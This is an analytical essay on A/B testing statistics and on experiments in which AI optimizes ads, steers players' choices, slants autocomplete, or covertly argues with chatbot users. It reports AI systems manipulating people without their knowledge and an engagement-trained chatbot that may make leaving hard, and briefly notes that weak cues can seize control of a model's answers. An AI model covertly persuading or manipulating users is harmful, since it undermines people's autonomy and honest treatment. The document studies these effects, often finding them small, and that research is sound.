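Companies tend to see stronger results when they begin testing than a few years later. They may have used up their best ideas. Kohavi offers another explanation, reported by UX Tigers, which is that companies new to testing prepare each change carefully, whereas experienced ones try many rough drafts because they trust the testing system to catch failures. If he is right, the falling average reflects the quality of the drafts more than how much room is left for improvement.

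Outsiders see only a selection of these tests. Kohavi and colleagues explain that detailed records reveal a firm's traffic and can identify its users. When AOL released supposedly anonymous search logs, reporters at the *New York Times* tracked down individual people. The companies in the rounded-button project therefore allowed only summary figures to be published, and Netflix published its gains only as multiples of an undisclosed baseline.

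Selection can bias the published figures in either direction. Software vendors and agencies often advertise large wins, and *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) warns that they also spread misleading ideas about the statistics. Even in GoodUI, a public collection of test results that includes failures, the median lift in 85 of its tests was 3.9%, compared with 0.1% in the review of 1,001 tests, perhaps because companies still choose which tests to share. But a firm with a very profitable trick has good reason to keep it from competitors and regulators, so the largest effects may never become public.

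Most company tests are also short. Analytics Toolkit's *What Can Be Learned From 1,001 A/B Tests?* reports a median duration of 30 days, and some effects take longer to develop. *The Price is Right* (Le and Deng, 2023) explains that in Airbnb's pricing tests, the effect on revenue can change direction and settle only after months. Holdout groups extend measurement to perhaps nine months.

These experiments measure clicks, bookings and revenue, which software can count the same day. They don't measure what people believe, because a change of opinion leaves no such record. To detect a slow shift in users' political views, for example, a company would have to survey them repeatedly and keep a holdout group on the old version for years.

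## Mathematical limits on finding and combining small effects

A language model can write a million wordings for a shop's button at little cost, so an optimizer no longer runs short of ideas. Its gain depends on how much better the best wording performs than the average one, how many visitors it takes to find that wording, and whether separate improvements add up. The mathematical limits are fairly firm for the search for a single best wording, but much weaker for the combined effect of many small improvements.

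### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose the true effects of all possible button wordings follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation τ. The share of wordings that lie more than z standard deviations above the average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The best of N wordings lies about where that share equals 1/N, which gives

best of N ≈ τ√(2 ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm grows slowly, and its square root grows more slowly still. The formula runs a little high. The exact average is 3.24τ for the best of a thousand wordings and 4.86τ for the best of a million, so a search a thousand times as large finds a wording only 1.5 times as good.

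Nine in ten of Qubit's tests changed revenue by less than 1.2% in either direction, which implies a τ of roughly 0.73% if the effects follow a bell curve centered on zero. If effects on purchases vary as much, the best of a thousand wordings would raise the purchase rate from 5% to 5.12%, and the best of a million would raise it to 5.18%. These figures are probably too high, because Qubit's tests covered much more varied changes than the wording of one button.

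They also assume that the shop knows the true effect of every wording. In practice it has to pick the wording that looks best in a test, and the expected true effect of that wording is smaller:

true effect of the apparent best = best of N × τ / √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of each wording's measured result. If the shop has ten million visitors to divide among the wordings, adding wordings leaves fewer visitors for each.

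| Wordings tested | Visitors per wording | Lift from the true best | Expected true lift from the apparent best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 500,000 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 3.6% | below 0.05% |

With this much traffic, the shop gains most by testing 20 to 30 wordings. It could test more by dropping weak wordings early and sending their visitors to the stronger ones, but ten million visitors would still be far too few to test a million wordings.

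The formula assumes that every wording comes from the same bell curve. An optimizer that learns from its results, as Miikkulainen's software did, can get around the formula by writing the next batch in the style of the winners, which shifts the whole curve upward. Experiments would have to determine how far the curve can shift.

### Fat tails

On a bell curve with a τ of 0.73%, Bing's longer advertising headline, which raised revenue by 12%, would lie 16 standard deviations above the average. Such a result would practically never occur. Real effects must therefore include more extreme values than a bell curve allows, which statisticians call a fat tail. In the simplest version, the share of ideas with an effect larger than x shrinks only as a power of x:

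share above x ∝ x^(−α),

best of N ∝ N^(1/α).

A smaller α means a fatter tail. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives an α of about 1.31 for changes to the Bing search engine. With that value, trying a thousand times as many ideas makes the best one found nearly 200 times as good, compared with 1.5 times if effects followed a bell curve.

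Taken literally, this would remove any practical upper bound. On the fitted curve, a typical idea changes the measured outcome by about 0.003%, one idea in a thousand improves it by more than 0.26%, and one in a million improves it by more than 51%. But the main outcome in the Bing data is the share of searches in which people find what they were looking for, which can't exceed 100%. If that share were already 70%, no idea could raise it by more than 43%. For a shop where 5% of visitors buy, the same curve would predict that every visitor buys once the shop has tried roughly 100 million ideas.

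The curve describes only the range in which Bing has data. The largest effect Azevedo and colleagues measured on this outcome in 1,466 tests was a 1.5% lift. The tail has to thin out somewhere above that, but the tests do not show where. The tails were also thinner for two measures of long-run Bing use, which are harder to change than a single search. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to smaller and newer products.

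Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) conclude in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that when effects have fat tails within the observed range, a company should test more ideas, possibly with fewer users for each, because the rare large successes show up even in small tests. AI probably helps more by proposing very different ideas than by rewording one idea many times, since the Bing headline change was a new layout, not a new phrase.

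### How many people a test needs

Most effects are small, and the number of people needed to detect them follows from a short calculation. Suppose a test has n people per version, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Luck then typically makes the two averages differ by √(2σ²/n), the standard error of the difference. A result is statistically significant if the measured difference is at least about two standard errors. To reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to be larger still, about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives

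n ≈ 16σ² / δ².

Because δ is squared, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

For a purchase rate of 5%, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A relative lift of 0.1% raises the rate to 5.005%, so δ is 0.00005, and

n ≈ 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00005² ≈ 304 million

per version. A 1% lift takes about 3 million. Even Bing's tests are far smaller than 304 million users per version, so an ordinary shop cannot reliably detect a 0.1% lift.

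Testers can soften this limit by including the same visitors in many tests at once, as Bing did with almost all its users, so testing a hundred features does not take a hundred times as many people. The limit also matters less because an optimizer can make money without statistical significance. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that if adopting a change costs nothing, Bing should adopt it even when luck alone would produce a result at least as good about one time in three. Many of these choices would be mistakes, but the average gain would be positive.

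Tailoring, by contrast, multiplies the need for data. If a shop wants to learn separately which wording works for each of 100 groups, it needs 304 million visitors per version in every group. That adds up to about 30 billion visitors per version, several times the world's population.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a rule from the statistician Andrew Gelman that detecting a difference in how two groups respond takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. The rule assumes the difference is half the size of the overall effect. Each of two equal groups contains only half the people, and comparing their results combines the errors of both, so the standard error is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference half as large therefore requires four times the precision, which takes 16 times as many people.

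Learning from a single person is harder still. An optimizer would have to observe 400 decisions with each version to detect even a 10-point shift in a choice that someone otherwise makes half the time. Few people make the same kind of purchase 800 times, and those who do will change in the meantime.

### Pooling data across groups

An optimizer can use a statistical model that assumes similar people respond similarly, so that data on one group helps predict how another will respond. If two or three traits explain most of the differences in how 100 groups respond, the optimizer only has to estimate how those traits affect responses, which takes far less data than 100 separate tests.

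Such models make it easy to overstate the gain from tailoring. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. By design, no assignment in the simulation could do better than a random one, but the usual method still reported an employment gain of about 60%. Published estimates of the gain from real programs of this kind range from 22% to 75%.

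The error arises because the program picks the city with the highest predicted chance of a job for each person, so it tends to pick cities where the prediction is too high. If a model is also used to estimate how well these choices work, nothing corrects the error. Training separate models for choosing and for evaluating does not reliably help, because both can be wrong in the same direction. Bastani and colleagues found this kind of model-based evaluation in all but two of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in a leading management journal.

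In a randomized trial, some people happen to get the option the model would have chosen for them. A sound check compares their real outcomes with everyone else's. The original refugee researchers have since made estimates that do not rely on a model, and they found real gains. The evaluation method is at fault. Tailoring may still work, but a claimed gain from it is credible only if it comes from this kind of comparison.

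### Simulated test subjects

Language models might further reduce the data needed by predicting how people will respond before anyone runs a test. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments with 105,165 people. They prompted the model to answer as a range of Americans would, then compared its answers across the experimental conditions to predict each effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at r = 0.85, at least as well as human forecasts did. They were also accurate for studies that the model could not have seen in training. The economist Bickley reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature*.

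Even mediocre predictions would help an optimizer. Choosing by prediction captures a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation between predicted and true effects. If that correlation were only 0.3 among a thousand wordings for one button, picking the wording with the best prediction would give an expected lift of 0.7%, compared with 0.4% from testing all thousand on ten million visitors. The shop could also use the predictions to choose the 20 wordings it tests.

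But the 0.85 correlation probably does not carry over to such a choice. It comes from experiments on very different subjects, where some effects are obviously larger than others, whereas wordings for one button differ very little. In megastudies, which compare many treatments for one outcome, Hewitt and colleagues found lower correlations, about as good as those of pooled expert forecasts, and experts are poor at picking the best nudge. The predictions also exaggerated the size of effects throughout. In Meta's email test, a prediction model's first choice did poorly.

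Later evidence is mixed. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies matched the pattern of human answers 36% better. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews evidence that language models can also predict the results of economic field experiments, but less reliably where gender, ethnicity or social norms matter.

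*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) tested whether language models that give more realistic answers also predict treatment effects more accurately. The link was weak in a test using three models and an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Choosing the models and prompts that gave the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects worse. Two further experiments, with 20,785 people, showed the same pattern. The mismatch between realism and accuracy was larger for behavior than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred changes in behavior from changes in attitude. This weakens the case for relying on realistic answers to predict effects, especially effects on behavior such as purchases and votes.

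A safer use is to add predictions to real data. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when this makes an experiment more precise. The predictions account for some of the variation between people, which leaves less noise. If they correlate at 0.5 with what individuals do, a test needs 25% fewer people. This reduction is useful but tiny compared with the hundredfold increase in people needed to tailor to 100 groups.

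### Correcting the winner

Whatever the source of the candidates, the winner's measured effect is usually too high. The standard correction, called shrinkage, pulls a noisy result toward the average of similar changes:

corrected effect = m + (measured effect − m) × τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where m is that average. The fraction is the weight that Maier's group gave to the study of bedtime reminders. It is close to 1 for a precise test and close to 0 for a noisy one.

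The rounded buttons make a good example. Their measured lift was 55%, with a standard error of about 26%. With m at zero and τ at 0.73%, the weight is

0.73² / (0.73² + 26²) ≈ 0.0008,

and the corrected lift is about 0.04%. The three large repetitions later gave a combined lift of 0.21%. Shrinkage would have come within a fifth of a percentage point of that result without a single additional visitor.

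This correction assumes that effects follow a bell curve. If their distribution has fat tails instead, small measured gains should be shrunk more and large ones less, because a large gain is then more likely to be real. In a typical Bing test, the standard error is 0.0224%. A measured lift of 0.045%, just large enough to be significant, shrinks to about 0.018% under a bell curve that matches Bing's results and to about 0.006% under the fat-tailed one. A measured lift of 0.1% shrinks to 0.04% under the bell curve but only to about 0.08% under the fat-tailed one. A company that assumes a bell curve may therefore dismiss its best ideas. Mudd and colleagues at Meta adjust the shrinkage for each test, so that very strong results remain almost unchanged.

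### Why many large effects cannot coexist

Correcting individual results doesn't show how many such effects can operate at once. *The Piranha Problem*, by Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, considers the claim that words associated with old age slowed students' walking by 13%. If a few words can do that, presumably so can many other things, such as a ringing phone, a magazine on a table or the weather. If 100 such influences each changed walking speed by 13% and were present or absent at random, together they would often nearly double a person's speed or cut it almost in half. People's walking speed doesn't vary that much from day to day, so most of the supposed effects must be much smaller or must cancel one another.

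The name comes from the idea that a tank stocked with many piranhas will soon contain far fewer. The mathematical core is a limit on correlations. If p causes are uncorrelated with one another, and rᵢ is the correlation of cause i with the outcome, then

r₁² + r₂² + … + rₚ² ≤ 1.

The square of the correlation between a cause and an outcome is the share of the outcome's variation that the cause accounts for. The shares of uncorrelated causes cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most 1/r² such causes can each have a correlation of r with the same outcome. At r = 0.2, the maximum is 25.

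A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.41 when the cause is present half the time, which is close to the average of 0.43 that Mertens and colleagues reported for nudges. At most about 25 independent nudges of that strength could act on one behavior, and together they would account for all the variation in it, leaving none due to price, habit or taste. The original priming results that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected averaged 0.72, and at most eight independent effects of that size could act on one behavior.

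Correlated causes can be more numerous, but they partly duplicate one another. Causes can also interfere with one another. Tosh and colleagues point out that an influence that slows people by 13% in one experiment might then speed them up in the next, depending on what else is present. An optimizer could not rely on such an effect for long, because any change to the rest of the page might reverse it.

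### Many tiny effects pointing the same way

The limit is far looser for small effects. A change that raises a purchase rate from 5% to 5.25% has a correlation of about 0.006 with buying, so the theorem allows about 31,000 such changes.

It also applies to causes that vary independently, whereas an optimizer sets them all in the same direction. Let a be the size of each push, up or down, and k the number of pushes. Then

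typical total when chance sets the directions ≈ a√k,

total when all point the same way = ak.

In the walking example, suppose each of the 100 influences changes speed by 1% instead of 13%. Random combinations would then change a person's speed by only about 5%, which is believable. But someone who could set all 100 to "faster" would raise the speed to 64% above average. So everyday behavior can look stable even if coordinated pressure would shift it a lot.

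The same holds for the shop. If a thousand changes each lifted purchases by 0.1% and compounded fully, they would raise the purchase rate from 5% to 13.6%. If the changes were switched on and off at random, together they would explain only about a thousandth of one percent of the variation in who buys, so the piranha theorem does not come close to ruling them out.

The total will probably fall short because many of the changes would win over the same customers, a page has room for only so many elements, and people notice only some of them. Tosh and colleagues give an example with 20 larger influences, each strong enough to raise a 50% chance of an action to 62%. If all 20 pointed the same way, they would raise the chance from 1% to 99%. Tosh and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because no one can predict an individual purchase or vote that well.

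These arguments rest on plausibility and do not show where the gains level off. Company practice rarely settles the question, because analysts usually assume that small effects add up, as Mudd and colleagues do when they total a year of results and Azevedo and colleagues do in their model of Bing. Airbnb's holdout comparison is compatible with some saturation but also with fading. A better experiment would give randomly chosen groups none, a quarter, half or all of the same changes at the same time. If the second half added much less than the first, the gains would be leveling off.

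Language models show that many small effects can, in principle, combine into a large one. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) reports that weak and seemingly irrelevant cues can add up to near-complete control of a model's answer, and researchers can query a model thousands of times to measure them. Individual cues also influence AI shopping agents more than they influence people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that nudges moved human choices by about 10 percentage points and often moved the agents' choices several times as far.

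## Experiments in which AI tunes wording, images or choices

How much an optimizer gains by learning from past results is a matter for experiments, and Meta has run one on Facebook advertisements.

### Training a language model on clicks

Since November 2023, Meta has offered advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. Its first models imitated examples of good rewriting. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe training a successor on Facebook users' clicks.

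Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image and the same target audience. The team arranged these texts in pairs and trained a scoring model to predict which of the two had the higher click rate. The language model then wrote new texts, the scoring model graded them, and the team adjusted the language model to maximize

score − β × drift − α × length,

where drift measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties. The length penalty was there because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

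For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers were randomly assigned to receive wording suggestions from either a model trained on earlier users' clicks or an imitation model. The click-trained model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a 6.7% relative lift. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true lift could be very small. The study counted clicks and did not survey the people who saw the ads. They could tell they were looking at an ad, but few would have guessed that earlier users' clicks had shaped its wording.

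Both groups of advertisers had an AI tool, so the 6.7% gain does not compare AI with human writers. Some of the gain may also come from having more texts to choose from rather than from better wording, since advertisers with the new model created 19.9 text variations on average instead of 16.8, and Meta's delivery system favors the variations that perform best. However, Jiang and colleagues used a small model and trained it only once, on old data. A larger model that kept learning from live clicks might do better. They chose clicks as the target because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, but a text that attracts more clicks may not sell more.

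### AI-made ads against human-made ads

University researchers compared AI-made and human-made display ads from Taboola, a company that places ads on other companies' websites. According to BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*, they analyzed more than 300,000 ads, with over 500 million views and about three million clicks. MediaPost gives raw click rates of 0.76% for the AI-made ads and 0.65% for the human-made ones, a relative lift of 17%. Under very tight statistical controls, the two kinds performed about equally.

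AI-made ads that people took for human work attracted more clicks than either human-made ads or AI-made ads that looked artificial, according to a summary by the Technical University of Munich. Hiding the source may have helped, but these ads may also simply have been better, since the researchers did not randomly assign which ads looked human-made.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey studies in which people saw an AI-made and a human-made ad side by side and chose the one they preferred. When both ads were tailored to the viewer's personality, 51.1% of choices went to the AI ad, which is no clear difference. In the second study, with 800 people, the ads used general techniques such as appeals to authority or popularity, and the AI ads won 59.1% of choices. People who correctly recognized an ad as AI-made liked it less, but 29.4% of participants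 chose an AI ad even though they knew its origin. These preferences are weak evidence about sales, because people on a real website usually see one ad at a time and ignore it.

### Live tests of layout and ranking

AI systems can also propose which changes to test. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that studied data on web forms and hypothesized that centered forms with a soft shadow convert 3.8 times as many visitors. A Fortune 500 consumer brand then showed the new design to a random half of a page's visitors. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶), but this does not confirm the 3.8 figure, because with enough visitors even a 1% lift would produce a p-value that small. The 3.8 figure came from comparing existing forms, which may have differed in other ways.

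*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) tested a language model that reordered the homes recommended by a property company's chat assistant. For a month, a random half of the assistant's users saw the reordered recommendations. Clicks rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, in relative terms. Arranging a visit takes much more effort than clicking, so the model probably favored homes that suited people better. That makes the gain at least as much an improvement in the service as an influence on users.

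Predicting which version will win without a live test has proved harder. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports several attempts to forecast A/B test results with language models. The forecasts' apparent accuracy reflected which outcomes were common in the collection of tests. Once adjusted for that, they were no better than chance, and rewording the prompts made no difference.

### Steering people in a simple game

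Software can respond to each person's choices as they make them, whereas an ad is the same for everyone. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained AI systems to respond this way in three computer games.

In the first game, players chose repeatedly between a left and a right square, and some choices earned them a cent. Before each choice, the AI system decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and its goal was to make players favor one square, the target.

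Training on live players would have taken too long, so the team trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game, then trained the steering system on this imitation. The steering system learned to place the target's rewards where the player was likely to find them, and to use up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was almost certain to choose the target.

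The system got 157 new players to choose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. It had reached 76.4% against the imitation of human players. A system that had practiced on a standard learning algorithm reached only 58.1% against the same imitation, so steering people well required an accurate model of how they choose.

In one of the other two games, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By choosing when the rare shapes appeared, the system raised the average number of errors in 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7, an increase of 0.6 percentage points in the error rate. In the other, a trust game, players decided how much money to hand to a partner, the amount tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. As the partner, the system repaid generously at first and little later, and it earned more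 than a partner that repaid at random. When the team gave it the goal of a fair outcome, it made the two players' earnings more equal.

A later contest with 3,521 players tested other ways of steering people in the square-choosing game. The players did not know that an algorithm was placing the rewards. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem describe their entry, a hand-written rule that used no trained AI. It delivered the target's rewards in a regular pattern and broke the pattern whenever the player strayed. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, which Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report as the best result of any entry. But the organizers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that methods based on mathematical models of learning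 worked best, perhaps because it compares the entries differently. Either way, a simple psychological rule steered people about as well as the neural network had in 2020.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of d = 1.16, larger than the average for any group of nudges. But this figure is based on each player's average over 100 choices, which varies much less than a single choice and so makes d larger. For a single choice, a shift from 50% to 70% is a d of 0.4.

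Even 20 percentage points is a lot, but the game was unusually favorable to the optimizer. Players had no reason to prefer left to right, each reward was worth a cent, and the system controlled the payoffs. A shop that rationed its discounts this way would be changing what customers get, not just how it is presented. The nearest everyday parallel is an app that controls when users receive points, prizes or other people's likes. *Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of such systems, finds that they change the overall pattern of a person's choices instead of pushing each choice separately, and proposes a way to detect them.

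### Images altered to fool machines

A computer can calculate tiny changes to a photo's pixels that make an image-recognition network mistake an elephant for a clock. People still see an elephant, but Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that such changes have a small effect on human perception too. Researchers had assumed for years that the changes did not affect human vision.

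In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants viewed two almost identical versions of the same photo for as long as they wanted. In a typical trial, they had to say which version looked more like a cat. The photo did not show a cat, but one version had been altered to make neural networks more likely to classify it as one. Participants' choices matched the networks' roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The smallest alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the largest by at most 16. Larger alterations produced a larger bias.

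*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, an earlier critique, found that agreement between people and machines on adversarial images fell to near chance once experimenters controlled for superficial cues such as color and for the answer choices. One experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues had a good control. The second photo carried a mirror image of the same alteration, so both photos were equally distorted, but only one pushed the networks toward "cat".

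The effect appeared because participants had almost no other basis for choosing. Veerabadran and colleagues note that under ordinary viewing conditions, the main content of a picture determines what people see. The experiments also measured judgments of resemblance, which are very different from purchases or votes. A shop that altered its product photos this way would probably gain far less than 3 points.

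*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) calculated small image changes using neural networks with extra training that makes them harder to fool. In a task with nine categories, the changes strongly disrupted people's judgments of what a picture showed, so the range of 3 to 7 points is not an upper limit on how much altered pixels can affect perception. But making a shopper mistake one object for another is deception about the product, like a false claim about stock.

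### Autocomplete with a slant

Writing assistants can influence people as they write about their own views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that their posts leaned toward that side, and their answers to an opinion survey afterwards leaned the same way.

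Two further experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group saw suggestions of about 24 words that favored testing and could accept them with the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote alone. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about one point, that is a d of almost 0.5.

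This is a large effect, but part of it is ordinary persuasion, since the suggestions contained arguments. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing without help, and their opinions shifted less. Only the difference between the list group and the group that received suggestions reflects how the arguments were delivered, which is the part that counts as subtle optimization. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who saw the suggestions but accepted none of the words. Because they chose not to use the suggestions, they may differ from the control group in other ways.

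In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw the AI's slanted suggestions moved toward its position, while the control group did not. Most people who had seen the suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The influence was subtle in the sense that they would not have named the assistant as a reason for their opinion.

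*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one explanation, that people writing with an AI stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones on the screen. Or people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects. Four of the six people who wrote the *Science Advances* paper also worked on the 2023 study. Social priming replicated only for teams that included an original author, so an independent test would be valuable here.

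### Whether warnings help

The second autocomplete experiment also tested two defenses. The researchers told some people before they wrote that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards that they had been. Neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who got no warning.

Warnings have worked better in other experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified items with advice from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two experiments, those who knew about the risk of errors followed its bad advice less often. In a third, a general warning did not stop people from following bad advice while the AI was helping them, but it made them less likely to repeat its mistakes when they later worked alone. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans took part in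 a test of open conversation with ChatGPT. It persuaded them less when they had read that it was biased toward the other party.

The type of task may explain the difference. In a classification task, people can check the advice against the item in front of them, and in a conversation they know which claims come from the chatbot. With autocomplete, the AI's ideas blend into the writer's own text, so a writer who wants to discount them may not know which ones they are. No experiment has compared the same warning across all these tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

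### When tailoring to the person pays

An optimizer could use what it knows about each person to tailor its messages. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) separated two kinds of tailoring. The study asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks of similar appeal, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. For some people it matched its manner of speaking to their personality, and for others it framed its arguments around their values and personal background. The rest got both kinds of tailoring or neither. The tailoring did not change the recommendation or the evidence behind it.

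Matching the chatbot's manner had no reliable effect on the rankings. When the chatbot tailored its arguments, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The comparison had only 120 people on each side, so the true difference could be from about 12 to 36 percentage points. Tailored arguments also moved rankings closer to the chatbot's. People noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, so the method was only partly subtle, but they did not rate the chatbot as more correct or trustworthy.

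Earlier studies disagree about whether tailoring works. Rahman and colleagues reported that ads matched to people's inferred personality raised clicks and purchases. A review of 57 studies of printed health materials also found a benefit from tailoring. But political messages that an AI wrote for people's demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In large studies of AI conversation, the model's prompt and training mattered more than tailoring.

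The measured effect of a tailored message depends heavily on what the study compares it with. Suppose half of a shop's customers are cautious and half are adventurous, and two ads raise their purchase rates by different amounts.

| Who sees what | Cautious customers (points) | Adventurous customers (points) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees ad A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone sees ad B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
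| Each group sees the ad that suits it | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Each group sees the wrong ad | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without tailoring, a competent optimizer would show everyone ad A, the better ad overall, so tailoring adds only 0.5 points. Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones inflates the gain to 1.5 points. One of the positive studies that Rahman and colleagues cite made this comparison with political ads, whereas the studies that found no gain compared tailored messages with untargeted ones. Meguellati and colleagues' test of personality ads doesn't measure the value of tailoring, because both the AI and the human versions were tailored.

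The effect also depends on which outcome is measured. In one experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe, matching a system's style to the user improved people's opinion of the system without making it more persuasive. In another, a chatbot's personality affected how much people trusted it but not how much they gave to charity. Studies that ask people to rate messages can therefore find a benefit that does not appear in people's choices. However, in the *AI-Supported Information Seeking* experiment, a flattering tone had its own statistically significant effect on attitudes to a little-known voting system, though it was smaller than the strong effect of slanted information in AI search results.

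The last difference is in the data used for tailoring. Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher, suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) that demographic information may be too broad to help much, while values and past behavior reveal more. In the stock experiment, people's values bore directly on how to weigh growth against risk. In politics, knowing someone's age and party may add little to a good general argument. Teeny also warns that tailoring can backfire when it feels invasive, and thinks AI is for now more useful for choosing who sees an ad than for personalizing the message.

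The 24 points from the stock experiment are a poor guide to what tailoring adds in a shop. They come from a full conversation about options that were about equally good, and people change a ranking more readily than they spend money. A shop would also need far more data to tailor its messages.

### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

In 2023, the companion-chatbot company Chai Research published tests of a method for making conversations longer. Its researchers trained a scoring model on signs that a user would keep talking. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30% in relative terms.

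These lifts are far above the 1% or less typical of company tests, and the weak starting point probably explains much of the gap. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, which left a lot of room for better replies, and better replies improve the product itself. The "up to 70%" figure also comes from the most successful version, and the winner's curse tends to exaggerate the best result. As at Netflix, the short-term measure overstated the gain in the outcome the company cared about, since retention rose less than half as much as conversation length. Neither measure can distinguish users who stay because the conversation is good from those who stay because the chatbot makes it hard to leave.

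## Experiments with chatbots that persuade covertly

Chai trained its chatbot to keep people talking. A company could also train one to push a view or a product a little at a time, whenever a suitable subject comes up. That would be covert persuasion, in which the person does not know that anyone is trying to change their views or choices. A covert chatbot goes beyond adjusting presentation, because it also chooses which facts and arguments to give. But people who take those arguments for neutral help do not recognize them as influence, so experiments with such chatbots help to show how far unnoticed influence can go.

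### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The most direct test is a field experiment by Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their view.

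Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

One open conversation shifted the views of many people in the group that had it, so the covert effect wasn't small simply because views on this policy were too firm to move. The small effect would be less informative without that comparison.

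The covert effect is uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between any two groups. By this rough calculation, the true effect could be zero or as large as 0.12 standard deviations, which is about 6 percentage points on an evenly split question. Adjusting for each person's starting view would narrow this range, and dropouts would widen it.

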